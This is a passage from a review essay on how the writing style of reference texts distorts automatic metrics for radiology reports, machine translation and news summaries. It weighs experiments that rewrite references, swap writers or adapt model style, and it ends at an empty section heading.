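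The physicians' counts are not an ideal standard either, because they ignore severity. In a Lebanese case, the radiologist had ruled out consolidation and signs of pneumonia, but the output reported both. The physicians counted one error. Banerjee and colleagues cite the low RadGraph F1 of 0.35 as a failure of the metric, since it partly reflects harmless rewording of normal findings. But a false report of pneumonia could lead to needless treatment, so a low score seems reasonable, even if it is low partly for the wrong reasons.

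### Copied wording and unchecked rewrites

The shifts in the table overstate the effect of style alone. The team asked GPT-4 to insert errors but "keep the other lines exactly the same", so the outputs were edited copies of the standardized references, with the same sentences in the same order. Two radiologists in one Boston department would write in a similar style but still word their reports differently. The rise in BLEU-2 from 0.23 to 0.70 reflects both shared style and copied text, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. These outputs scored 0.65 to 0.71 out of 1 on RadGraph F1, whereas MedGemma scored only 30.3 out of 100 after tuning on MIMIC-CXR reports. The versions of the metric may differ, but real outputs are clearly much less like their references. To give the two texts a common style without copied sentences, the team could have had GPT-4 rewrite each original report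 twice, independently, and used one version as the reference and the other as the basis for the output.

GPT-4 rewrote the reports, generated the errors and acted as the judge behind FineRadScore. The rewriting instructions told it to make its "best guess" at unfamiliar abbreviations. If it guessed wrong, the mistake would appear in both the standardized reference and the output. When GPT-4 later compared that output with the original report, it might misread the abbreviation in the same way and miss the discrepancy. This would make FineRadScore look more stable than it is.

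A clinical expert checked only 10 of the 240 rewrites for changes in content. Even if all ten were faultless, the true rate of faulty rewrites could be as high as 26%. One published rewrite begins "Single frontal view of the chest", as does the MIMIC-CXR report used as a style guide, but the original reference doesn't mention the view. In the airway thickening example, the rewrite states that nothing has changed significantly since earlier examinations, although the reference mentions no earlier examination. These additions probably came from the rewriting. The developers acknowledge that GPT-4 may occasionally have added or removed errors when it standardized the reports. Where that happened, part of the shift in score is due to content rather than style.

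### Real outputs and rewritten references

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, avoided the copying by scoring real outputs from nine X-ray models on four public datasets and rewriting only the reference reports. OpenAI's o3 produced up to 12 versions of each reference, changing one reporting habit at a time, such as whether the report uses headings or continuous prose, whether it lists normal findings, whether it describes each part of an organ or the organ as a whole, and which synonyms it uses. A separate call to o3 compared each version with the original and rejected it if the clinical meaning had changed. The model made up to five attempts at each version.

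Thirteen radiologists helped check the results by comparing 480 of the rewritten references with their originals. They judged 89.4% of the pairs equivalent and found a minor discrepancy in 9.4% and one that could change treatment in 1.2%. This is a far better check than reviewing ten reports. But the radiologists were instructed to treat a report that lists every normal finding as equivalent to one that gives only the main abnormalities. They could therefore judge a pair equivalent even if the rewrite deleted "no pneumothorax", which is a claim about the patient. This means the experiment covers conventions about which findings to report, as well as wording.

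For each habit, the team calculated how much the score shifted for every combination of model and dataset, in units of the metric's normal variation between such combinations. It then took the interquartile range of the shifts, the width of their middle half. A metric can have a small range even if every score changes, as long as they all change by about the same amount. This makes the range useful for studying fine-tuning gains, because a gain is distorted only when the scores before and after tuning shift by different amounts.

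| Metric | Average spread over the 12 rewrites | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |
| RadCliQ | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |

One rewrite shows how such uneven shifts arise. Some radiologists write that the heart size and mediastinal contours are normal, and others write "normal cardiomediastinal silhouette". The mediastinum is the space between the lungs, so the two phrases cover the same area. On one dataset, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports, and the instruction-tuned MedGemma 4B used it in 0.7%. When o3 merged separate parts of the anatomy in this way, MedVersa's score on RadCliQ, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, rose by 0.07 and MedGemma's fell by 0.13. The difference between the two models changed by 0.20, although neither had generated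 new reports. Fine-tuning MedGemma to use this phrasing would presumably recover some of the loss.

GREEN scores can also change drastically. In one case, the model CheXagent missed a granuloma, a small nodule that is usually harmless, but correctly described the normal findings. GREEN gave its report 0.833, which is what the formula gives for five matched findings and one significant error. After o3 condensed the reference's normal findings into a summary, the judge found no matches and the score fell to 0. CRIMSON is probably more stable largely because it ignores normal findings.

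Shifts of this kind can reverse a comparison between models. On MIMIC-CXR with the original references, the model Libra had a significantly better RadCliQ score than another model, CheXOne. Across the 12 kinds of rewritten reference, Libra was significantly ahead on only two, level with CheXOne on four, and significantly behind on six. But this result was unusually fragile. Jeong and colleagues compared pairs of models across the four datasets, and of these 144 comparisons, a typical rewrite reversed the order and changed the statistical conclusion in 7.6% for RadGraph F1 and 7.0% for RadCliQ. Combining several habits, as real radiologists do, generally increased the number of reversals.

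The team scored only the findings section, which exaggerates one of the 12 effects. When o3 moved a sentence from the findings to the impression, the scored reference lost that sentence, so its content changed. The other rewrites don't have this problem. The experiment doesn't compare any model with its own fine-tuned version, so it shows how easily style can change the difference between two scores, but not how much of any published gain style explains.

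### Rephrased outputs

Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, rewrote the model outputs but not the references. The outputs were reports from seven models that describe chest CT scans. The models shared an image encoder but differed in their language models or training setups. The researchers instructed a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to rephrase the reports while preserving their clinical meaning, and scored the reports with eight metrics before and after rephrasing.

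The general text metrics (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore) fell for every model, by between 1% and 49%. The change in RadGraph F1 ranged from −42% to +69%, depending on the model. MedGemma's gain from fine-tuning was 38%, so a change of wording alone can apparently produce a larger gain. But these are percentages of the original scores, so a small change to a low score looks large, and RadGraph's developers built it for X-ray reports, not CT. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody independently checked the edits, so some of the 69% may come from findings that LLaMA added, dropped or altered.

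GREEN and a metric called CRG changed least when reports were rephrased. CRG compares lists of abnormalities, each marked as present or absent, so wording has little effect on it. The team had clinical experts rate 175 reports to see whether the stable metrics were also accurate. GREEN had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.70, followed by RadGraph F1 at 0.53. The general text metrics were between 0.26 and 0.35. CRG's correlation was negative, so a stable metric can still rank reports in the wrong order.

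The choice of cases may have made CRG look worse than it is. For each model, the team picked the 25 reports on which the eight metrics disagreed most. This makes a report more likely to be picked if CRG disagrees with the other metrics, and such reports may be rare in ordinary use. The same selection makes GREEN's 0.70 hard to generalize. Only two reviewers rated the reports, with a second opinion on ambiguous cases.

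Sharma and colleagues also inserted errors into the reference reports, mostly by swapping left and right or reversing negations, and scored the altered reports against the originals. Even with several errors, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02. GREEN fell by 0.08 after one error, 0.13 after two and 0.61 after several, and RadGraph F1 fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40. RadGraph F1 responds strongly to both errors and rewording, so a rise after fine-tuning could come from fewer errors or from wording closer to the references.

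### Faithful paraphrases and false reports

*AgentsEval* compares the two kinds of change using 100 chest CT reports. For each report, the experiment produced three paraphrases, from light to strong, and three versions with increasingly false content. The table gives the scores for the findings section, out of 100. AgentsEval is also the name of the paper's metric, in which a language model lists the clinically important points, looks up each one in both reports and compares them.

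| Version of the report | BLEU | BERTScore | AgentsEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | 23.8 | 92.8 | 97.0 |
| Moderate paraphrase | 8.2 | 89.5 | 96.7 |
| Strong paraphrase | 8.0 | 89.2 | 96.5 |
| Slight changes of meaning | 83.3 | 97.9 | 76.6 |
| About half of the sentences altered | 60.5 | 95.0 | 35.4 |
| About 90% of the statements altered | 39.7 | 92.2 | 10.6 |

BLEU scores an almost entirely wrong report higher than a correct, lightly paraphrased one. BERTScore ranks the same wrong report above the moderate and strong paraphrases. In one example, a report that wrongly described the patient's lymph nodes and heart as enlarged had a BLEU of 0.80 out of 1, while a paraphrase that kept the original findings had 0.06.

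As in *ReXamine-Global*, the false versions have an unfair advantage, because they keep the original wording wherever the content is unchanged. Few models produce a near-copy of the reference with some facts reversed, so BLEU will usually not misrank real reports this badly. The comparison is most relevant to normal and nearly normal scans, where a model that has memorised a hospital's stock sentences can reproduce much of the reference.

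The AgentsEval metric separates false reports from paraphrases well, but its many steps add little. On two sets of reports in which physicians had marked the errors, its correlation with the marked errors was 0.93 for both. A single short prompt asking a language model how similar two reports were in meaning reached 0.93 and 0.90. The strength of the model matters more than the number of steps. With Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, the metric failed to distinguish false reports from paraphrases.

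*AgentsEval* doesn't name the model that rewrote the reports or mention any check by clinicians. The scores suggest that a check was needed, since paraphrases of the impression section score only about 80 and paraphrases of eye angiogram reports about 78. Either the metric is more sensitive to wording in those texts, or some of the paraphrases changed the meaning. The boundary between paraphrases and changes of meaning is also debatable. The paper's example of a slight change of meaning is replacing "tiny lesion" with "small lesion", which many radiologists would regard as a matter of style.

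Simple substitution avoids such doubts but tests much less. *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation* covers scans of the heart's arteries. To test the effect of wording, the researchers replaced half of the words for severity with percentages, so that "severe stenosis" (narrowing) became "80% stenosis". CIDEr, a word-overlap metric that gives more weight to distinctive phrases, fell by 0.50, while the paper's new metric, CSM_CCTA, didn't change.

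A reader can see exactly what changed in this test, and nothing else could have changed by accident. But the test favors the new metric, CSM_CCTA, which uses fixed rules to convert each description of a narrowing into one of four grades. A word and a percentage that fall into the same grade must therefore score the same. The test doesn't show how the metric handles phrases that the rules don't include, and the developers warn that their rules may miss expressions peculiar to one institution. The substitution also slightly changes the meaning, because "80%" is more precise than "severe".

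Unlike CRG, CSM_CCTA also did well against expert ratings. On 30 reports not used to set its weights, its correlation with radiologists' scores was 0.97, compared with 0.70 for the next-best metric. It did less well at choosing the better of two reports, agreeing with the experts in 115 of 160 cases (71.9%). When the researchers deleted key clinical details, its score fell in proportion, while BERTScore fell only about a third as fast. All the rated reports came from one hospital and one model, so the 0.97 correlation may not hold elsewhere.

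### Language models as rewriters

In every experiment that uses a language model to rewrite text, the model may change things that nobody asked it to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this problem in an experiment on reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant if it had begun with a vowel, and vice versa, and to change nothing else. The first letter should have no effect on the score.

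GPT-4o corrected the typing errors as well. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the review stopped beginning with a vowel, so a simple comparison of the two texts would suggest that the vowel had cost it two points. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the new text to begin with a vowel again. The typing errors stayed corrected, and the score stayed at −5.6. For a text that has the feature of interest to begin with, their estimate of the feature's effect is therefore

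Effect = score(rewrite of the rewrite) − score(rewrite)

Both texts in this comparison have passed through GPT-4o, so its unrequested corrections affect both and cancel out. Across the whole experiment, comparing originals with single rewrites gave a false effect that grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double rewrite kept the estimate close to zero.

None of the radiology experiments above used this correction. In the six-hospital study, it would have meant having GPT-4 turn each standardized reference back into the hospital's own style and using that text in place of the original. Any difference in score would then be harder to attribute to GPT-4's tendencies. Jeong and colleagues' design partly controls for this problem, because o3 wrote all 12 versions and its general tendencies should affect them similarly. This helps more when comparing rewritten versions with each other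 than when comparing one with the original.

The correction assumes that the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature under study without interacting with it. The first assumption often fails for radiology reports. Rewriting a full report in a terse style can remove the normal findings, and a model that then restores the full style must either leave them out or invent them. The double rewrite therefore works much better for changes a model can undo, such as wording and headings, than for changes in what a radiologist chooses to mention.

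*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes rewriting part of the metric. A language model rewrites both the reference and the output as short sentences, each giving one finding at one location, and then pairs the sentences that agree. Rewriting both reports in the same way removes many differences in style before they are compared. In 597 of 599 tests, the metric scored a version of a report with synonyms higher than one with the opposite meaning.

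A metric that rewrites reports can also hide or create errors. RadSEM's rules delete comparisons with earlier scans, so a model that has learned to write "unchanged" without seeing an earlier image is not penalized for it. If a report mentions a paired organ without giving a side, the rules produce one sentence for the left and one for the right. So if the reference has a left effusion and the model writes only "pleural effusion", the rewritten output could contain a false finding on the right.

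Even a perfect rewrite of a radiologist's report keeps the radiologist's mistakes, so a model that correctly reports an effusion the radiologist missed loses points whatever style the report is rewritten in.

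## Studies that vary who wrote the reference or the label

Another way to test whether a score depends on style is to change the writer. Instead of having a language model rewrite a reference, researchers ask a second person to write one for the same case. The differences between the two texts are then real ones, but they may include disagreement about the case. Suppose that radiologists A and B report on the same X-ray, and that B also rewords A's report without changing its findings. For a model's output o and a metric M, replacing A's report with B's changes the score by

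M(o, B) − M(o, A) = [M(o, A reworded) − M(o, A)] + [M(o, B) − M(o, A reworded)]

The first bracket is the effect of style, and the second is the effect of judgement, meaning what B saw in the image and thought worth mentioning. A study that replaces one writer with another measures only their total, so it can show that the score depends on the writer but not why.

### Tests with unfamiliar writers

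A writer's habits can affect a score even on tests that don't involve comparing prose. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three language tests written by paid annotators, people who write or label examples for a dataset. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A minority of the annotators wrote most of the examples in each dataset, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

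Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, with and without a code identifying who had written each example. The code contains no information about science or common sense, yet adding it raised accuracy on all three tests, although the rise on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The model had presumably learned individual habits, such as making the correct answer longer than the wrong ones. It may be able to do this without the code, because when BERT was trained to identify writers from the text alone, it recognised the most productive CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. On MNLI, the scores were below 0.5.

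They then held out all the examples by five less productive writers, trained on the rest, and compared accuracy on the held-out examples with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. They did this for five such groups per dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without writer code | Accuracy with writer code | Change on unseen writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | −12.4 to −23.3 |
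| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The 23-point drop is a rough estimate because it comes from a group that wrote only about 44 questions, but all five OpenBookQA groups show a large drop.

Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers' questions are just harder. They held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the questions were just harder, these few examples shouldn't help much. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly at all on MNLI. The model had therefore learned something specific to the writer, though this could include favourite subjects as well as phrasing.

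The effect can also be small. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) describes a classifier that detects anxiety in social media posts. Its F1 was 89.3% when no author appeared in both training and test data, and about 0.7 points higher with a random split.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) applies the same idea to labels, using fine-tuned large language models. In its annotator split, the test labels come from people who labelled none of the training data, though the same texts may appear in both sets. A label has no prose style, so when two people label the same text differently, the difference reflects how they judge it.

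The most relevant design for radiology tests a model on reports by writers who are not in its training data. In MIMIC-CXR, many of the same radiologists probably wrote both the training and the test reports, so a model's score includes any gain from learning their reporting habits.

### Literal references in translation

Translators tend to follow the sentence order and wording of the original, so their translations read less naturally than text composed in the target language. Linguists call this translationese. References written this way give literal machine translations an advantage on BLEU, because there are fewer ways to translate a sentence literally than freely, so a literal output is likely to share words with a literal reference.

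Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, studied 22 systems that had translated English news into German for the 2019 round of WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. They commissioned a second reference translation from ten professionals and had other linguists paraphrase both references. In a pilot, the linguists changed very little. The final instructions were to paraphrase as much as possible, note the key concepts and write without looking at the original sentence, and use synonyms and a different sentence structure.

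With the original references, BLEU's ranking of the systems agreed with the human ranking at a Kendall's τ of 0.72. τ rose to 0.76 with the second translation and 0.79 with paraphrases of the original. At 0.79, BLEU put about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the same order as the human ranking than it did at 0.72. On the 2018 test, paraphrasing raised τ from 0.75 to 0.91. Five of the six metrics tested on the 2019 data agreed better with the human ranking when they used the paraphrased references, and the sixth metric's agreement didn't change.

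The second translation changes both style and judgement, while the paraphrases change little besides style. Human raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for accuracy than the original references (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), so better content can hardly explain the better agreement. The matching phrases also suggest that style is the reason. The winning system's most frequent four-token match with the standard references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times, whereas its top matches with the paraphrases included "Wheeling, West Virginia".

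Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems of their own. They trained the first only on translated text, and the second also on natural German paired with machine translations into English (back-translation). The third used another model to make its output more natural.

| | Translated text only | With back-translation | With naturalness editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
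| BLEU, standard references | 39.4 | 37.9 | 34.6 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.9 | 12.7 |

With standard references, BLEU gave its highest score to the system that people rated lowest. Using paraphrased references produced the correct order, but by margins of only 0.2 points. The researchers had chosen the methods they tested because BLEU was known to underrate them.

More recent work shows that fine-tuning passes the literal style on to the model. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had expert translators examine examples from a dataset used to fine-tune translation models. The translators found that more than a fifth of the text was unnatural in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three versions of the data: the original translations, the same translations polished by GPT-4,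 and GPT-4's own translations. Translators ranked the resulting models from 1 (best) to 3. For English–Chinese, the average ranks were 2.3 for the original data, 1.4 for the polished data and 2.2 for GPT-4's own translations. For German–English, they were 2.3, 1.7 and 2.0.

GPT-4's translating ability alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Polishing also slightly raised a quality score that uses no reference, so the more natural style didn't reduce accuracy. Much of the original training data came from earlier WMT tests. A model trained on it learns to write like WMT's translators, which would raise its overlap score on the next WMT test.

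WMT's references are also no longer the best translations available. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found that human judges had ranked the reference first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, the judges marked errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments.

The 2024 English–German test has two human references, so Kim and colleagues scored one against the other with chrF, which compares sequences of characters. They used only the 288 segments where the translation being scored had no marked errors. When the other reference also had none, the average score was only 59.9 out of 100, which shows how much two good translations can differ. When the other reference contained an error, the average fell to 52.2. Some of this fall probably reflects harder sentences, because scores from a metric that uses no reference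 also fell.

Replacing human writers with AI models creates a similar bias towards those models. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) built references for the 2026 competition from seven models' translations. On the segments that also had a human translation, the chrF ranking of 30 systems agreed with human ratings about equally well with either kind of reference (τ of 0.83 and 0.82). But GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the machine references, came first on chrF and eighth in the human ratings. Some references may be nearly identical to its competition entries, so its chrF rank may reflect more than shared style. Still, chrF can rank most systems well while badly overrating one whose output resembles the references. A model fine-tuned on the reference writers' texts has the same advantage.

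### News summaries and their references

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared summaries from fine-tuned and prompted models. BRIO had been fine-tuned on one news collection at a time, and T0 on many tasks that included news summaries. GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarize the article in a given number of sentences. Three people judged the summaries of each of 200 recent articles, half from CNN and half from the BBC. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was best or tied for best on 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, compared with 36% and 20% for BRIO.

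On the standard test sets, however, GPT-3's ROUGE-L was 7 points lower than BRIO's for CNN and 20 points lower for XSum, a collection of BBC articles. The researchers collected the votes on other articles to avoid any that GPT-3 might have seen in training, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

T0 led GPT-3 by about 4, 6 and 15 ROUGE points on the three collections it was trained on. It trailed by about 1 point on the fourth, Newsroom, which was not in its training data. This is what one would expect if much of the advantage came from training on each collection's style of reference, although the collections also differ in other ways.

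The CNN references are the bullet points that accompanied each article online. The XSum reference is the article's opening sentence, which is removed from the text that models see, so neither is a summary in the usual sense. The opening sentence can contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, and a model fine-tuned on such pairs learns to supply details that are missing from its input.

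In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), raters judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that the article supported it. On XSum, only 37% of the references were faithful, compared with 57% and 58% of the summaries by two fine-tuned models and 97% of those by an instruction-tuned GPT-3. When the researchers put five XSum references in GPT-3's prompt as examples, the share of its summaries that were faithful fell to 77%. Learning from these references made the content worse, yet ROUGE-L tended to rank less faithful systems higher (τ of −0.27).

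Zhang and colleagues then hired six freelance writers to summarize 100 of the articles. Of 100 new summaries checked, 93% were faithful. When these summaries served as the references on XSum, the relation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. The choice of writer can therefore reverse how a metric relates to faithfulness. But the freelancers differed from the original writers in both style and accuracy, and they had also read the full articles, including the opening sentence, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

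### Several references per case

Adding references by other writers may reduce the distortion that one writer's habits cause in a score. *References Matter* (2025) tests this on three collections that have between 4 and 11 human summaries per document. It first scores each human summary against the others for the same document. In the collection with 11 summaries per document, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for the same document differed by about 35 points on average. The scores of all the tested models' outputs differed by less than 20 points.

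The researchers then drew one reference at random for each document, ranked the models, and repeated this 100 times. With ROUGE and BLEU, the rankings from different draws agreed only weakly or moderately on two of the three collections. On the collection with 11 summaries, the usual version of ROUGE, which takes the best match among the references, needed 5 to 10 references to be as stable as BERTScore with one.

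More references also brought the metrics closer to human ratings for older summarization models, but they made no difference or slightly reduced the agreement for four newer language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. People often rated the newer models' summaries above the human-written ones, so similarity to a human summary may no longer be a good measure of quality. The result for newer models is tentative because only four were tested.

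In translation, Freitag and colleagues found little benefit from combining references. BLEU with both standard translations had a τ of 0.75. Adding both sets of paraphrases left it at 0.75, below the 0.79 for one set of paraphrases alone. BLEU gives credit for a phrase that occurs in any reference, so literal outputs keep their advantage as long as the literal references remain in the set, while a free translation seldom matches the exact wording of a paraphrase. Using only the more accurate translation of each sentence gave a higher τ, 0.78, than combining references did.

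Later results are also mixed. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU agrees better with human preferences between chat answers when it uses more references written by language models, especially strong models. *COMET-poly* (2025) cites limited gains from extra references for a trained translation metric.

The benefit of adding writers probably depends largely on whether their habits differ. Drawing references at random, as in *References Matter*, mixes the writers, so their habits partly cancel out across the test set. Habits don't cancel out in a test set from one hospital, where every radiologist follows the same department's conventions. A second report from a colleague could reveal a missed finding but would do little to correct a bias towards local style. A report from another hospital would correct more of that bias, as would references like those Jeong and colleagues used, which were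 rewritten to follow other reporting habits.

### Disagreement among readers

Human ratings, the standard for judging all these metrics, also depend on who gives them. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the three readers unanimously chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles. For more than 60% of the CNN articles, at least one reader chose BRIO's.

Zhang and colleagues asked six people to compare the freelancers' summaries with GPT-3's, which were about the same length but copied much longer passages from the articles. Overall, the readers liked the two equally, but individual readers had consistent preferences that differed from one another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.07. When the same readers judged which summary contained more facts, α was 0.32. A narrow question about content evidently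 gives a more reliable answer than one about overall quality, though 0.32 is still low.

One of the six readers had also written some of the freelance summaries. This person wrote mostly in their own words, yet preferred GPT-3's heavily copied summaries in 57% of the 100 comparisons. That is close enough to half that it could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that people prefer to read the style they write in.

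## Experiments that adapt a medical model's style on purpose

Two radiologists can differ in their interpretations as well as their style, so researchers have more control when they change how the model writes. They can train it on a hospital's conventions, show it some of the hospital's reports, or give it a list of findings to write up. If the content stays the same, the rise in score measures the effect of style on that metric. Published experiments vary widely in how well they keep the content the same.

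### Fine-tuning with written style rules

Li, Renner and colleagues (2026), in *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, used CheXpert Plus, which contains 223,462 chest X-rays and their reports from Stanford. A language model compared pairs of radiologists' reports and listed the stylistic features each pair shared. The team merged similar features into written rules about section order, vocabulary, brevity and the wording of uncertainty, and added ethical instructions. They put the rules in MedGemma 4B's prompt, asked for five sections (narrative, history, comparison, impression and summary), and fine-tuned the model on 25,245 pairs of images and reports.

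On 2,000 reports for unseen X-rays, BLEU-4 rose from 0.006 to 0.308 and ROUGE-L from 0.171 to 0.484. The team interprets this as style alignment rather than better clinical accuracy, and attributes the untuned model's near-zero BLEU-4 to a format mismatch. The BLEU-4 formula supports this explanation, because a report that shares almost no four-word sequences with the reference scores close to zero, however accurate it is. ROUGE-L doesn't drop to near zero in this way, and it rose less than threefold while BLEU-4 rose about fiftyfold.

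Still, the experiment didn't hold content fixed. The model trained on whole reports, so it may have learned to recognise more effusions, or to guess the findings most common at Stanford. Two of the five sections, the history and the comparison, contain information that isn't in the image. Overlap in those sections isn't evidence that the model reads X-rays well, whether it copied the text from its input or guessed it.

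The rules reflect differences in disease as well as in style. To see how the reports vary, the team converted 2,000 of them into vectors and ran a clustering program, HDBSCAN, which produced five groups that the team describes as reporting patterns. The groups differ in disease at least as much as in prose. For example, one has an excess of pneumothorax and effusion, and another has an excess of pneumonia and consolidation. The latter has only 32 reports and carries the label −1, which HDBSCAN gives to items that fit no cluster. One group of 107 reports did stand out for its wordier style.

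Li and colleagues didn't compute a clinical metric, and they call for RadGraph F1, CheXbert labels and GREEN before anyone draws conclusions about clinical use. Adding just one of these might not have been enough to support such conclusions, because Jeong and colleagues found that RadGraph F1 and GREEN also shift with reporting practice. Of the nine metrics in that study, only CheXbert F1 and CRIMSON showed few if any statistically clear changes in how models compared, so those two would be better choices.

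The experiment also lacks a model fine-tuned on the same 25,245 pairs without the rules, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed, if anything. Ordinary fine-tuning would also have taught section order and phrasing, since the reports show both. The paper doesn't state whether the untuned model received the same prompt. If it didn't, asking for the five sections might have produced part of the rise. It is also unclear whether training started from the pretrained or the instruction-tuned MedGemma, which write in different styles.

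### Examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a style from sample reports in its prompt, without training. Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, tested this with 11,998 Mayo Clinic reports on CT pulmonary angiography, a scan that looks for blood clots (emboli) in the arteries of the lungs. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1-70B read the radiologist's findings section and wrote the impression, which is the report's conclusion. Neither model saw the scan. The radiologist's findings supplied most of the content, and the models had to decide which findings to include, what they meant together, and how to word them.

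The team set aside 599 reports for testing and drew examples from the other 11,399. They ran each model with no examples, with a fixed set of 3, 5 or 10 random examples, and with the 3, 5 or 10 reports whose findings most resembled the current case. The table compares using no examples with using the most similar reports. Its ranges cover different numbers of examples and different temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). ROUGE-1 is the unigram F1 described earlier, and ROUGE-2 is the same measure for word pairs.

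| Metric | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, similar reports | LLaMA, no examples | LLaMA, similar reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.348–0.366 | 0.441–0.468 | 0.252–0.374 | 0.365–0.497 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162–0.177 | 0.259–0.289 | 0.094–0.171 | 0.202–0.323 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.256–0.273 | 0.353–0.381 | 0.172–0.276 | 0.294–0.425 |
| BERTScore | 0.273–0.300 | 0.351–0.382 | 0.121–0.302 | 0.262–0.435 |

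In one case, the radiologist's impression had two lines, "Negative for acute pulmonary embolism" and "Mild bibasilar atelectasis" (slight collapse at the base of both lungs). With ten similar reports in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote the same two lines and scored 1.0 on ROUGE-L. Without those examples, it wrote "No evidence of pulmonary embolus", also reported the mild atelectasis, and added that the right ventricle, mediastinum and lymph nodes were normal. This version scores only about 0.29 if list numbers count as words, even though it gives the doctor the same answer about the clot and mentions the same abnormality.

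If GPT-4o had kept its own wording but left out the normal findings, its two lines would have scored 0.60. The difference in which findings were reported, a matter of reporting convention, therefore accounts for 0.31 of the gap, and the difference in wording, which is purely style, accounts for the other 0.40.

Copying the usual phrasing doesn't help when a radiologist departs from it. In another case, the reference was "Negative CT angiogram of the chest". GPT-4o, again with similar reports in its prompt, wrote that there was no embolism, nodule or airspace disease and that the heart was mildly enlarged. Its report scored 0.087, and the only "word" it shares with the reference is the list number 1.

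The gain of about 0.1 in GPT-4o's ROUGE-1 doesn't measure style alone, because the retrieved reports on similar cases also suggest content. If most of them mention atelectasis in the second line of the impression, they show the model both the phrase and that the radiologists consider the finding worth a line. For a lung nodule, the examples may supply the recommended follow-up. Some may come from the same patient as the test report, since the team split the data by report and the 11,998 reports came from 10,681 patients.

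Fixed random examples are a better control for style. The model gets the same ones for every patient, so they contain no information about the current case. They also show what reports conventionally mention, and if most of them are normal, they may make the model more likely to call other scans normal. In Sorin and colleagues' tests, fixed examples also raised the scores, but by less than similar reports did. Some of that difference may still be style, because a similar case also shows how the hospital words that particular finding.

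In *GPT-4o in radiology*, Mahyoub, Wang and Khasawneh (2025) used MIMIC X-ray reports and also found that similar cases helped more than random ones. They conclude that the method makes the summaries more accurate, but they measured this with BERTScore, ROUGE and METEOR, which can't distinguish accuracy from a closer match in wording. Sorin and colleagues claim only better textual alignment.

Sorin and colleagues had a radiologist review the 50 impressions with the lowest ROUGE-L from each model to find out why they scored low. The main problem in 37 of GPT-4o's impressions was wrong prioritization or redundant detail, while 34 of LLaMA's were cut off or malformed. Invented findings appeared in 5 of GPT-4o's impressions and 9 of LLaMA's, and omissions appeared in 3 of GPT-4o's and 4 of LLaMA's. Even among these lowest-scoring impressions, only about a fifth had an invented or missing finding.

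The largest category for GPT-4o combines two different faults. Burying an embolism under trivial findings could delay treatment, while adding a line about normal lymph nodes only wastes the reader's time. In one low-scoring case, the radiologist reported a negative chest in a single sentence, and GPT-4o listed nine points, including a thyroid nodule for which it recommended an ultrasound. Clinicians would have to judge whether that is redundant detail or a useful reminder. The review also left out high-scoring impressions, so it can't show whether a close match to the reference makes an impression more likely to be correct.

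### Writing up a fixed list of findings

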